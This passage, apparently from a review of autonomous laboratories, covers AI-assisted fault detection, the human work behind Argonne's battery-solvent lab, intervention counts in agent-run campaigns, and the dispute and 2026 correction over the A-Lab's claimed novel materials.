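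On recorded images, the statistical model detected 23 of 36 planted faults but also flagged six of ten normal wells as faulty. It tended to detect a partial release more easily when more liquid remained in the tip. It detected only one of six air bubbles, which were often too small for the webcam to show clearly.

The group then planted faults in live runs, with five trials for each combination:

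| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when Claude checked every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the liquid released | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid released | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only part of the liquid released | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

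Three successes in five trials are compatible with a true detection rate from 23% to 88%. The failures with water are still informative, because clear liquid in a clear tip is nearly invisible from the side and many laboratory liquids are colourless. The group suggests adding a camera above the plate to measure how much liquid arrived.

Checking every well with Claude improved the detection of partly released dye, which left a visible coloured column in the tip. It did not help with tips that never filled, because they look the same at the end as tips that emptied normally, and Claude tended to classify them as normal. The statistical model detected this fault better because it also used the image of the tip in transit.

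The live trials had one false pause, when Claude reported a fault in a normal well of water. The group does not calculate a false-alarm rate for them because the numbers are so small.

The system pauses the robot and alerts a person but does not correct the fault. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed release, at the next point where the program allowed a pause. By then, a robot that reuses the same tip for several wells may already have contaminated the next well. The Argonne group lists automatic retries and fresh tips as future work.

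### The Automata and Anthropic demonstration

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI models to operate laboratory and factory equipment (Fortune, 2026). The next day, Automata announced that its laboratory software had used MHS and Anthropic's model Claude to recover from a fault without human help.

In the demonstration, a robot arm went to collect a rack of tubes that was not in its expected place. Claude used cameras to confirm that the rack was missing, and the system found it in a centrifuge. Claude then proposed picking up the rack, putting it on the scanner and repeating the scan. Automata's software checked the proposal, revised the schedule and carried out the recovery. It then checked the camera image again before continuing the run.

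If the account is accurate, the machine carried out every stage of the recovery, from detection to the final check. But the account is a company announcement, and it doesn't include the number of trials, the failure rate or a comparison with a simpler program that searches every possible location. No technical paper on the demonstration appears to have been published. Anthropic explains how the standard works, but says only that Automata is using it for error handling.

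Automata also states that misplaced labware causes roughly 80% of the errors associated with its robot arms. Even if accurate, this figure does not measure how often Claude can solve the problem.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were also early users of MHS, created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any equipment moved, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of users' accounts. This tested prevention, since the system did not have to repair anything.

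In the same project, an agent noticed that a dose-response experiment had produced a poor fit, because the highest concentrations had saturated the measurement. It discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh one with the top concentration halved. The agent accepted the new result without human intervention.

The largest test came from QuEra, a quantum-computing company whose lasers must stay at a precise frequency. Its engineers had spent several months writing a program to restore the frequency after a disturbance, and it worked 58% of the time. Claude rewrote the program over hundreds of overnight trials. In the final test, the new version succeeded in 695 of 700 attempts, or 99.3%. Claude was not involved in those attempts, so the result measures the program's reliability, not Claude's ability to diagnose a fault during a run.

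### Known and unforeseen faults

Most of these systems faced faults that their developers had anticipated:

| System | Faults in the test | Preparation for those faults |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs, guided checks | Language models' own mistakes | Separate checks for common mistakes |
| AEGIS, code checker | 13 planted coding errors | A written rule for each error |
| LIRA | Racks and plates moved by hand | Training images with the same kinds of error |
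| ASHE | 46 staged misplacements and two natural ones | Training images of similar misplacements |
| AEGIS, pipette camera | Planted pipetting faults | Training on normal pipetting, plus a language model with three named faults to look for |
| QuEra's laser program | 700 induced disturbances | Development on the same set of disturbances |

A high score on anticipated faults does not reveal how many of a laboratory's faults a system would catch. That also depends on how common the anticipated kinds are and how the system handles the rest:

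share of all faults caught = s × d + (1 − s) × u

Here *s* is the share of the laboratory's faults that belong to the tested kinds, *d* is the detection rate for those kinds, and *u* is the detection rate for all others. Tests with planted faults usually measure only *d*. Suppose a system catches 97.5% of faults of the tested kinds and none of the others. It would catch 78% of all faults if the tested kinds made up 80% of them, but only 29% if they made up 30%.

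The value of *s* can be low even for a useful system. In the Liverpool laboratory's 2019 log, the mobile robot caused only 17% of the time lost to errors, so most of that time would still have been lost even with a perfect check on where the robot put its racks. Logs can't give an exact value for *s* because they leave out silent errors.

Models can also become less accurate at detecting familiar faults when the surroundings change. *LabRobFail* trained a vision-language model on simulated laboratory accidents of 11 types, such as slipping objects and skipped steps. The model correctly judged whether something had gone wrong 90.8% of the time in familiar settings, but only 71.0% of the time with new objects and backgrounds.

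Without the special training, the model scored 59.5% in the familiar settings and 62.8% in the new ones. The benefit of training therefore shrank from about 31 percentage points to eight. The trained model's accuracy in finding the moment of failure also fell, from 77.2% to 41.4%. This test changed the objects and surroundings but not the types of accident, so it does not show how the model would perform on a new type.

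The project also measured whether the model's advice helped simulated robots recover. Success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points across eight combinations of task and robot-control program, with 25 attempts for each. The overall success rate rose from about 41% to 50%. The advice probably helped, but half of the attempts still failed, even though the simulation included only the expected kinds of accident.

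The Argonne pipette camera has a better chance of detecting unforeseen faults because its statistical model learns what normal pipetting looks like and can, in principle, flag any visible departure from it. But Claude makes the final decision, and its instructions list only three types of failure: partial release, no liquid drawn up and missing tip. Claude might dismiss an unusual image that fits none of them. The group did not test the system with an unfamiliar fault.

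Work at the biotechnology company Genentech is a rare example of an agent facing a fault it did not understand. Researchers asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for water and a protein solution. Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect the liquid. But when the protein solution foamed, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles, according to noze. Anthropic reports that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the foaming errors as physical failures, not software bugs.

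The group also told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the group saved the lesson as reusable instructions. Future agents may therefore handle foaming well, but a test of foaming would then measure their response to a known fault. Similarly, Claude wrote a very reliable recovery program for the disturbances QuEra's engineers induced, but it could not diagnose problems with the physical hardware.

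A better test would keep some kinds of fault secret from the developers. An outside group could choose the faults and mix them with many normal runs to measure false alarms as well. Alternatively, developers could leave one kind of fault out of the training data and rules, then test the system on it. None of the studies in the table reports doing either.

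## Builders' accounts of the human work behind autonomy

Fault logs and controlled tests come from laboratories that already run, so they leave out the work of getting one to run, which often takes longer than the experiments. The fullest recent account of that work comes from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where chemists built a self-driving laboratory for battery liquids that react with air. In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe the methods they abandoned as well as the one they kept.

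### Argonne's search for a method that robots could use

A flow battery stores energy in tanks of liquid, which pumps push through a cell to charge or discharge the battery. Dissolved molecules carry the charge, but they slowly lose it by reacting with the solvent. The Argonne group wanted solvents in which one such molecule would last longer than in acetonitrile, the usual choice. To find them, it had to mix the charged molecule with many solvents, keep air out and measure how fast the molecule decayed. The molecule decays most slowly in the best solvents, so those also take the longest to test.

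The group's usual method was electron paramagnetic resonance (EPR), which detects unpaired electrons. The charged molecules have them and the decay products do not, so the signal fades as the molecules decay. A chemist filled each sample tube by hand in a glovebox, and a tight seal kept air out during the measurement, which took one to four weeks. The instrument measures samples one at a time, and an earlier study of 15 mixtures had needed four months of instrument time. At that rate, one measurement for each of the 188 solvents the group eventually tested would have taken about four years.

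Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) looked easier to automate. The group had a benchtop instrument with a robot that could load 120 tubes. Accuracy was not a problem, since the instrument gave decay rates similar to those from a much more powerful one. But the standard caps let in air, and the usual airtight tubes did not suit the robot's gripper, so people sealed the tubes with silicone cones and melted wax.

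Measuring the samples quickly enough and interpreting the spectra were both difficult. Each spectrum took three to five minutes, and samples that changed quickly needed frequent measurements. The group wrote a scheduler that returned to those samples more often, but still found it hard to follow more than ten at once. NMR could not detect the charged molecules directly, so software had to infer their decay from the peaks of other compounds. These peaks overlapped and sometimes shifted during the reaction. Machine learning could group and track them, but the researchers judged the results too ambiguous to use without close human supervision.

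Gas chromatography gave clearer peaks. Battery salts clog the instrument, so the chemists had to change how they prepared the charged molecule. Their results were still hard to reproduce, because the sampling needle punctured the seal on each vial and let air in. A nitrogen-filled canopy around the instrument only slowed the leak. The group then split each test into stages with fresh vials. This gave accurate results, but studying four chemical systems took 160 vials and 500 injections over 50 days.

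In the end, the group accepted less chemical detail in return for speed. The charged molecules are strongly coloured, so a plate reader can follow their decay by measuring how much light passes through each well of a plastic plate. In the first tests, people filled and sealed the plates in a glovebox and took them to a reader outside it. Control samples lost their colour from the top down, which showed that air was leaking through the sealing film. The group bought another reader, put it inside a glovebox and used a pipetting robot to fill the plates. With two readers and 384 wells per plate, the laboratory could test 768 samples a week.

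None of the three rejected methods had broken down, and Robertson and colleagues say all three would be perfectly acceptable in other contexts. Software could improve how a method was used, as the NMR scheduler did, but people had to decide that the method itself was wrong for the job. Similarly, the A-Lab's software could choose new ingredients but could not add a grinding step.

### Dissolving plates, dew and a lifted plate

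Manufacturers design most plastic plates for watery biological samples, and many battery solvents attack them. The researchers found this out by putting solvents into two kinds of plate by hand. In a polystyrene plate, a well containing a paint solvent turned black almost immediately, and several others did so over the next ten days, including one with a very common battery solvent. A plate made of a different plastic, cyclic olefin copolymer, held up better, although two fluorinated solvents clouded it within ten minutes.

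The group used the second plastic while its samples were mostly acetonitrile, assuming that any damage would be slower than the reactions it was measuring. When it later tested other solvents at high concentrations, it switched to expensive glass-coated plates. Without the test by hand, the damage could easily have caused an unnoticed error, because a plate reader only measures light and a clouded well might have looked like a change in the sample.

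Condensation caused a different error. In a glovebox test, droplets formed on the plate's seal within two hours and reflected light inside the wells, which shifted the measured spectra. The researchers linked the distorted data to the droplets, which were visible on the seal. Shaking the plate between readings, using less volatile solvents and replacing square wells with narrow "chimney" wells all helped, but the biggest improvement came from a new data-processing method that corrected for the shifts.

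But the narrow wells, which reduced a measurement error, made a mechanical one more likely because they left less room for the robot to be misaligned. Neither the plate reader nor the robot could have reported this trade-off. In one case the misaligned robot picked up the whole plate as it went to draw more liquid from another container. Robertson and colleagues do not say who noticed, and they describe no sensor that would have detected the accident. Their remedy is to check the alignment precisely beforehand.

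Some later samples contained ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at low temperatures. They are sticky, so the researchers had to make a tenfold change to the speeds at which the robot drew them up and released them. The right speed also depended on the size of the pipette tip.

### Running the finished laboratory

Once the plates gave usable data, machine-learning algorithms helped choose the next solvents to test. Argonne National Laboratory's press release *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research* reports that the group ran more than 6,000 experiments in five months, which would have taken five to eight years by traditional methods. Canter's *Organic redox batteries* (2026) reports that the group tested 188 of about 540 candidate solvents and that only three clearly outperformed acetonitrile. Lily Robertson, who led the study, told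 Canter that even those three might be unsuitable because of their cost or physical properties.

The press release says little about the manual work. People had to obtain about 150 chemicals and remove the dissolved gas from them by hand, on what Robertson and colleagues call a "punishing weekly schedule". They had to buy more than half, often from small suppliers, and this became the main limit on throughput. At 768 samples a week, 6,000 experiments would take about eight weeks, but the campaign took five months, perhaps partly because the laboratory did not have both plate readers from the start.

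Argonne's claims about speed use different measures. According to a Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS 2025), the laboratory's workflows can generate 500 times as much data as traditional research. This is plausible for raw throughput, since 768 samples a week is almost 900 times the pace of the earlier EPR study. The press release compares total time, and its figures imply a speed-up of 12 to 19 times.

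Machine learning contributed much less. Robertson and colleagues put its advantage over well-designed random testing at a factor of only two to three, and that advantage shrank as they used up the available chemicals. Most of the laboratory's speed probably came from running hundreds of small reactions side by side, which was possible only because people had found a suitable method and plates that withstood it.

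People also decided when to stop the search. It still found promising mixtures, but so rarely, and with so much effort for each, that the group no longer thought it worthwhile to continue. The group compares the decision to leaving a gold rush while still finding the occasional nugget, and notes that the literature rarely discusses when an autonomous search should end.

The group concludes that the digital component is "often the easiest part". It also warns that partial automation can create more manual work, because a faster robot uses more chemicals and clean labware and produces more waste. Few laboratories have automated supply, cleaning and disposal, so these chores may raise labour costs and tire operators. The paper does not report staff hours, but it has 11 authors, at least five of whom worked on the robots and software.

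### Accounts that count hours and interventions

*MatHarness*, a system of AI agents for computational materials science, comes with a simple way to classify this work. *MatHarness* (2026) divides human intervention into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is one-time human work that gives the system a new ability, such as turning a correction into a reusable rule. H_run is the human work each run still needs, such as setting the goal and deciding when to stop. As a laboratory runs more campaigns, the one-time work per campaign should fall towards zero.

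Human work may fall more slowly in a physical laboratory than in a computational one, because a new chemical can reopen a problem that people had already solved. The Argonne group doesn't need to rule out gas chromatography again for the same purpose, but it had to replace its plates when the solvents changed and adjust the robot for ionic liquids. Buying and degassing the chemicals counts toward H_run because every new solvent requires it.

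In the Liverpool group's catalysis experiment, reported by Yeow and colleagues, language models and a human team separately chose mixtures for a robotic laboratory to test for hydrogen production. The human team logged 34.65 person-hours reviewing results and planning ten batches of 16 experiments, or about 13 minutes per experiment. *La Agente Óptima* compares this with about one hour of reasoning by a language model in the same study.

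The comparison leaves out the manual work that both approaches needed. People prepared the stock solutions, replaced them at least every four days, and ground one of the powders with a pestle and mortar so that it would flow better. The human team's extra thinking may have been worthwhile, since its best mixture produced hydrogen at an average of 126 micromoles per hour over 15 repeats, compared with 117 and 103 for the best mixtures from two language-model runs.

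Yeow and colleagues also logged the models' mistakes. In one run of ten batches, the model's analysis failed at four, and people restarted it each time. In an earlier run without this monitoring, the model reverted at the sixth batch to an outdated recipe with less than half the best amount of platinum solution. The mistake affected all the remaining batches. The group later repeated the last four batches with a new prompt.

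One intervention at Liverpool changed the measurement. Some mixtures produced so much hydrogen that they overloaded the detector, which showed up as a split peak. The model could not have detected the split because it received only the area under each peak. As with the dew at Argonne, the fault was visible only to a person looking at the right evidence. After 20 batches, people reduced the time that samples spent under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15 and told the model about the change.

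In the longest physical campaign reported in *La Agente Óptima*, an agent ran a flow-chemistry platform called RoboChem-Flex for five days and eight hours and raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. The builders counted 69 messages from the operator to the agent, an average of three per experiment. The paper describes the operator's role as high-level oversight and necessary physical interventions. Some of the messages were probably questions or approvals, so the total doesn't show how many repairs the operator made.

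The same record shows that the platform was in use for 34 of the 128 hours and idle for the other 94, mostly because of nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. A technician had to certify that the vials were in the right places before any chemistry could begin. When the first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, the operator was suspicious and asked the agent to investigate. The agent analysed the raw spectrum and concluded that the measurement was sound because the reaction had made no detectable product.

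In a shorter campaign, the agent and the experimentalist each found part of a problem. The platform, RAISE, photographs droplets to measure the angle at which they meet a surface. Two measurements failed, and the software recorded both as 180°, far from the target of 65°. These false values biased the search against a promising range of mixtures. The agent recognised the recording error and proposed treating failed measurements as missing data. The experimentalist worked out that the measurements had failed because a backlight had shifted slightly, but the agent did not receive that information during the campaign.

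Some laboratories deliberately keep people in the loop. RoboChem-Flex lets chemists run its samples on instruments they share with other researchers. This can reduce the cost of a self-driving laboratory by as much as 90%, according to Chemistry World's *‘Human-in-the-loop’ approach could cut costs of robotic labs by 90%*. Building a cheap system still takes time, as well as programming, robotics and scientific expertise. Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues (2026) say in *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* that the need for this expertise often drives researchers towards commercial equipment, which many cannot afford.

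### What claims of autonomy leave out

Boiko and colleagues stated that people made no decisions in Coscientist's experiments, although people did carry the plates. Wu and colleagues write that the A-Lab and several other laboratories work with "minimal human intervention", which concerns how much people do rather than who makes the choices.

A laboratory can run without human decisions and still need frequent human intervention, or the reverse. If a technician carries every plate to wherever the software directs, people intervene constantly but make no decisions. If a chemist spends ten minutes a week choosing the experiments and robots do the rest, people intervene very little but make the most important decision.

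Both claims also depend on when the count begins. At Argonne, people chose the measurement method, the plates and the list of candidate solvents before the algorithms could select any experiments. A count that began with the first machine-selected experiment would leave out nearly all of that work.

Descriptions of the A-Lab differ on how autonomous it is. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) gives it as an example of full autonomy, with a loop that runs without human supervision. Wu and colleagues place it one level lower on a similar scale. Scientific American reports that people set the direction of research and decide what to test next. Early on, the A-Lab's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

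A laboratory whose robots work reliably can still produce a false result. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between carrying out planned operations reliably and producing claims that survive scrutiny. It says that people still set the goals and decide whether to accept the evidence in existing systems. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends assessing the whole system, including the people, so that a label such as "autonomous" does not hide who recovers from failures and confirms results.

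The table compares the human work in four systems. The first three rows mostly concern physical tasks, which a claim of minimal intervention should cover, and the last three concern judgement. Work marked "not reported" may still have been done. Argonne's column lists the most human work, partly because that system's builders set out to describe it.

| Type of work | A-Lab | Coscientist | ChemCrow | Argonne |
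|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying materials | People loaded and refilled powders | People prepared the stock solutions | Not reported | People obtained and degassed about 150 chemicals |
| Moving samples | Robots moved them until final storage | People carried plates between instruments | Not reported in detail; the syntheses ran on an automated platform | A robot filled the plates; their transfer to the readers is not described |
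| Clearing faults | People dealt with many of the exceptions | The agent corrected its code; an air bubble went uncorrected | The agent revised rejected procedures; physical faults not reported | People dealt with air leaks, damaged plates and dew |
| Giving hints | None reported | A user explained how colours absorb light | A user gave instructions for the dye search | People drew up the list of candidate solvents |
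| Interpreting data | Software during the campaign; people checked afterwards | The agent for the colour test; a student for the coupling reactions | No measured results returned to the agent, as far as reported | Algorithms guided later tests; people diagnosed distorted spectra |
| Redesigning the method | People reheated or reground 11 failed products | Not reported | Not reported | People rejected three methods and changed the plates |

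## The dispute over what the A-Lab made

Nature published the A-Lab paper on 29 November 2023, and critics disputed its main claim within days. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the robots had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Two more targets formed after researchers reheated or reground failed products by hand, bringing the total to 43.

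According to the article, none of the 58 targets appeared in the data used to train the A-Lab's recipe-writing software, and 52 had no previous synthesis reports, to the best of the group's knowledge. The group had removed any composition that appeared in a text-mined collection of syntheses from more than 24,000 publications or in a handbook of inorganic substances. It acknowledged that these checks were not exhaustive.

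Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised his objections on X and in a letter to Nature. In VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he said that some of the A-Lab's models of its samples were completely different from the measured data. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then asked him to work with her on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). PRX Energy published the analysis, by Leeman and colleagues, on 7 March 2024.

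### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Much of the dispute concerns compositional disorder. Two metals in a crystal can alternate in a fixed pattern or share their positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt crystal. If the arrangement is random, the X-ray pattern looks as if each position held an average of the two metals.

Most of the peaks depend on that average, so both versions produce them. Order shows up only in extra peaks or in changes to the heights of existing ones. If the atoms otherwise stay in the same places, the size of an extra peak depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays:

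intensity of an ordering peak ∝ (f_A − f_B)²

Here *f* is the scattering power of each metal, which roughly follows the number of electrons in its ion. Magnesium ions have 10 electrons and nickel ions have 26, so order between them should be easy to see. The tin and antimony ions in one of the A-Lab's targets have 46 each, so order between them would be almost invisible.

The calculations behind the Materials Project have the opposite limitation. They need a definite atom in every position and cannot represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so all their structures are ordered. Researchers can approximate disorder, for example by simulating a large block of crystal with a nearly random arrangement of atoms, but this takes more computing time. As far as Leeman and colleagues know, the Materials Project uses none of these methods.

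As a result, a known material can look like a new one. If chemists have recorded only the disordered version of a compound, the Materials Project may list the ordered version as theoretical. A search by formula can also miss the earlier work, because chemists often describe disordered materials as a series with variable proportions. A 1992 paper that Szymanski and colleagues now cite for their target Mg₃NiO₄ uses the formula NiₚMg₁₋ₚO, so a search for Mg₃NiO₄ would probably miss it.

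### The re-analysis by Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues

By the A-Lab's own classification, Leeman and colleagues write, 36 of the 43 claimed compounds were successes and seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. The 36 included the two compounds made with human help. The critics found four kinds of problem among them:

| Problem | Number of the 36 compounds affected |
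|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the X-ray data, often with strong peaks unexplained | 18 |
| Structure file different from the predicted structure | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, although chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem, but for 13 the only problem was a lack of evidence for order. Only the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ had no problem listed.

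For example, the fit for KMn₃O₆, a potassium manganese oxide, is very poor because it misses some of the main peaks. A known layered compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, matches the positions of the main peaks but not all of their heights. The critics therefore suggest that the sample contained one or more known layered oxides, but they do not claim to know which.

The eight changed structure files came from a step that involved people. When a refinement fitted badly and the A-Lab's researchers suspected disorder, they repeated it with a disordered version of the target. The researchers had evidently recognised compositional disorder in some samples, although Palgrave told Chemistry World that the team could not deal with it. They may not have realised that chemists already knew many of the disordered compounds.

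#### Mg₃NiO₄

The Materials Project predicted that the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two targets made with human help, would have the same basic crystal structure as table salt, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. That order would give an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The structure file supplied with the article also had the two metals mixed.

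Leeman and colleagues estimated the composition from the length of the crystal's repeating unit. Under Vegard's law, a rule of thumb for mixed crystals, this length changes in proportion to the composition. It is 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the A-Lab's structure file. The share of nickel among the metal atoms is therefore:

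(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The recipe called for 0.25. The sample therefore appears to have had the right composition but a disordered structure, which makes it a member of a well-studied series of magnesium nickel oxides.

The heat of the furnace helps explain this result. Random mixing increases a crystal's entropy, which matters more at high temperatures. At the 1,000 °C the A-Lab used for this target, ideal mixing would lower the free energy by about 31 meV per atom, while the calculated driving force for making the ordered crystal was only 11 meV per atom. This comparison is rough because it ignores any energy cost of mixing, but it suggests that the disordered crystal was the more likely product.

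#### The tin-containing lead pyrochlore

The lead tin antimony oxide Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is harder to judge. It was one of five lead antimony pyrochlores the A-Lab reported. Pyrochlores are oxides that share a crystal structure. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five compounds in 1985 and 1986.

The calculated X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues obtained a good fit with the disordered compound and some tin oxide, so the X-ray data could not support a claim that the A-Lab's sample was ordered. Because the patterns are so similar, the fit does not prove that the sample was disordered either.

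The critics' reasoning is less convincing for the hafnium version. They group hafnium with tin and indium as elements that XRD can hardly distinguish from antimony, but hafnium has 72 electrons and antimony has 51, so order between them should be easier to detect. The critics' own refinement still pointed to the disordered structure for this compound too.

#### Missing peaks and missing elements

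In other samples, XRD could have shown whether the structure was ordered. The predicted structure of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ would give a strong peak at 17.9°, which the A-Lab's pattern lacks. Order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would produce a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

For some targets, the critics also questioned whether all the elements had entered the crystal. They fitted the pattern of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ with a known potassium titanium phosphate and separate chromium oxide, which explained several peaks that the A-Lab's fit had missed. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost the same as that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, which contains no calcium, so XRD alone gives little evidence that the crystal contained calcium.

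The A-Lab's refinement software was poorly suited to finding such problems. Its developers trained it to reduce the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. Leeman and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong peak shape can increase this mismatch as much as an unexplained peak, although the unexplained peak is usually far more serious. A missing ordering peak may barely affect the mismatch even when it rules out the proposed structure.

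#### Conclusions and limits of the re-analysis

The critics accepted that three of the 58 targets had probably formed, and so put the success rate at 5%. The three were CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂, and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, which had required human help. Other researchers had already reported all three by the time the A-Lab paper appeared, so the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

They contrast this 5% with a claimed rate of 78%, but the two figures use different denominators. The 78% was 43 of 55 targets, which excluded three compounds with doubtful calculations. Out of all 58 targets, the original claim was a 74% success rate with human help.

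Leeman and colleagues also worked from digitised plots instead of the raw data. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed each pattern by adding the plotted difference between the measured and calculated curves to the calculated curve. Without the instrument's settings, they had to estimate the peak shapes. They do not claim that their fits are definitive, and for some targets they only matched the peaks to possible compounds, without a full refinement.

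This limitation makes the estimated amounts of each compound in a mixture less certain than some other conclusions. Anyone can check the original plot of Mg₃NiO₄ for a peak at 21.1°, and earlier reports of a compound do not depend on the plots.

### The A-Lab team's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 to Palgrave's first objections. He provided more data, which VentureBeat described as evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could refine the X-ray data better, but said the group wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what a human could do with its data.

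This reasonably answers complaints about the quality of the software's analysis, but not doubts about the compounds themselves. The original article presented 41 novel materials as a finding, so readers needed to know whether that finding was right. Evidence about ingredients is also limited, because a measurement of a mixed powder's overall composition gives an average across all its compounds and cannot show whether the atoms in any of them are ordered.

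The group also argued that the A-Lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made, after which human chemists could improve the synthesis. Leeman and colleagues rejected this because they thought the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds could support the opposite conclusion. When the group argued that the materials were "new to the A-lab", Leeman and colleagues replied that this would make the article's title and abstract highly misleading.

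Giving an outside view, Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was very interesting and worthy of high-level publication, but currently better suited to molecules than to inorganic solids. Changing the composition of a molecular compound usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one element can partly replace another while the structure stays the same. According to Latturner, this is why many of the A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns.

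### The correction of January 2026

Nature published a correction on 19 January 2026, nearly 26 months after the original article. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the main results have changed:

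| Result | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made by the robots | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Of these, made from literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |
| Of these, recovered by active learning | 6 | 6 |
| Inconclusive targets | None | 4 |
| Targets made, including those with human help | 43 | 38 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

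The team removed one target, the zinc chromium iron oxide Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, so it was not new even to the platform. The critics had identified this compound as a disordered oxide that chemists described in 1970.

The team manually checked the original X-ray data for the other 40 reported successes. Where the researchers suspected a mixed crystal, they estimated its composition from the size of its repeating unit, as the critics had done for Mg₃NiO₄. They concluded that 36 targets were present and that XRD could not establish whether the other four were. Nature sent this re-analysis to peer reviewers.

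These 36 compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Their list includes the two targets made with human help and Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, none of which is in the team's 36, so at most 33 compounds can be on both lists. At least three of the team's 36 must therefore come from the seven that the A-Lab had classed as partial successes.

The team's explanation of "novel" is hard to reconcile with the original article. There, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that the targets were new to the laboratory and, separately, that 52 of them had no previous synthesis reports. They also wrote that the A-Lab had to simulate the targets' X-ray patterns because no experimental reports existed. In the corrected version, they instead write that this was because nobody had provided the A-Lab with such reports. They also removed the claim about the 52 targets and now acknowledge earlier reports of the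 same or closely related compositions for many of them.

Neither Palgrave nor Schoop appears to have published a response to the correction. The correction addresses their complaint about the title and abstract, but does not resolve the disagreements about whether the targets formed and how pure they were.

### Did the targets form?

The two sides disagree partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if the product has the target's crystal structure and overall composition, whether it is ordered or partially disordered. They argue that computed databases can represent only ordered structures, even when the real material is partly disordered. They have since added this rule to the main text of the article.

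Leeman and colleagues reject this rule because order affects a material's properties. In spinels, for example, how the metals are distributed among the positions affects magnetism and electrical conduction. They also say that a disordered product does not confirm a prediction of an ordered one.

The team's rule is reasonable for someone who only needs a powder with a particular composition, but it is less suitable for testing predictions. Szymanski and colleagues say their high success rate shows that calculations can identify compounds that chemists can make. That conclusion is weaker if many of the products lack the predicted arrangement of atoms.

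The count depends heavily on the choice of rule. By the critics' analysis, about a dozen of their 36 samples, including Mg₃NiO₄ and the five pyrochlores, probably contained a disordered version of the target with roughly the right composition. All of these would count as made under the team's rule, although the team lists Mg₃NiO₄ separately because people helped make it.

The rest of the disagreement mostly concerns the 18 poor fits. The team's manual re-analysis is probably the better evidence because it used the original measurements and went through peer review, but the researchers were assessing their own results and still relied on XRD. Measuring the elements in individual grains would be a useful check, especially for targets such as CaNi(PO₃)₄, where a known compound gives almost the same XRD pattern.

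Studies of the same compounds by other groups would also help. Leeman and colleagues cite a preprint by Yamamoto and colleagues on Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, one of the A-Lab's claimed successes. Yamamoto's group found that the atomic layers stack differently than the Materials Project had predicted. This counts against the predicted structure, but it does not directly show what the A-Lab's sample contained.

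The share of false successes therefore depends heavily on whose analysis is right. The team's re-analysis found four of 40 reported successes (10%) inconclusive, while the critics rejected 40 of 43 (93%).

### Were the products pure?

Purity is less disputed. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 36 samples contain prominent by-products, probably because the reactions did not finish.

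The corrected count therefore includes every sample found to contain the target, even if the target made up less than half of it. At least three of the 36 originally fell below the A-Lab's own 50% threshold.

Leeman and colleagues consider even that threshold unusually low. Chemists normally try to make a new solid nearly pure, because the compounds in a mixed powder are hard to separate and measuring the powder's composition gives only an average across them. Purity is also hard to estimate when the fit is poor, since the unexplained peaks may come from unidentified substances.

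The A-Lab classed the barium zirconium tin oxide Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a success, which required more than half of the powder to be the target. The critics' refinement instead gave 44% barium tin oxide, 21% of a known disordered oxide containing both tin and zirconium, and the rest unreacted starting materials. If the critics are right, the sample would miss the 50% threshold even if the disordered oxide counted as the target. These percentages are approximate because they come from digitised plots.

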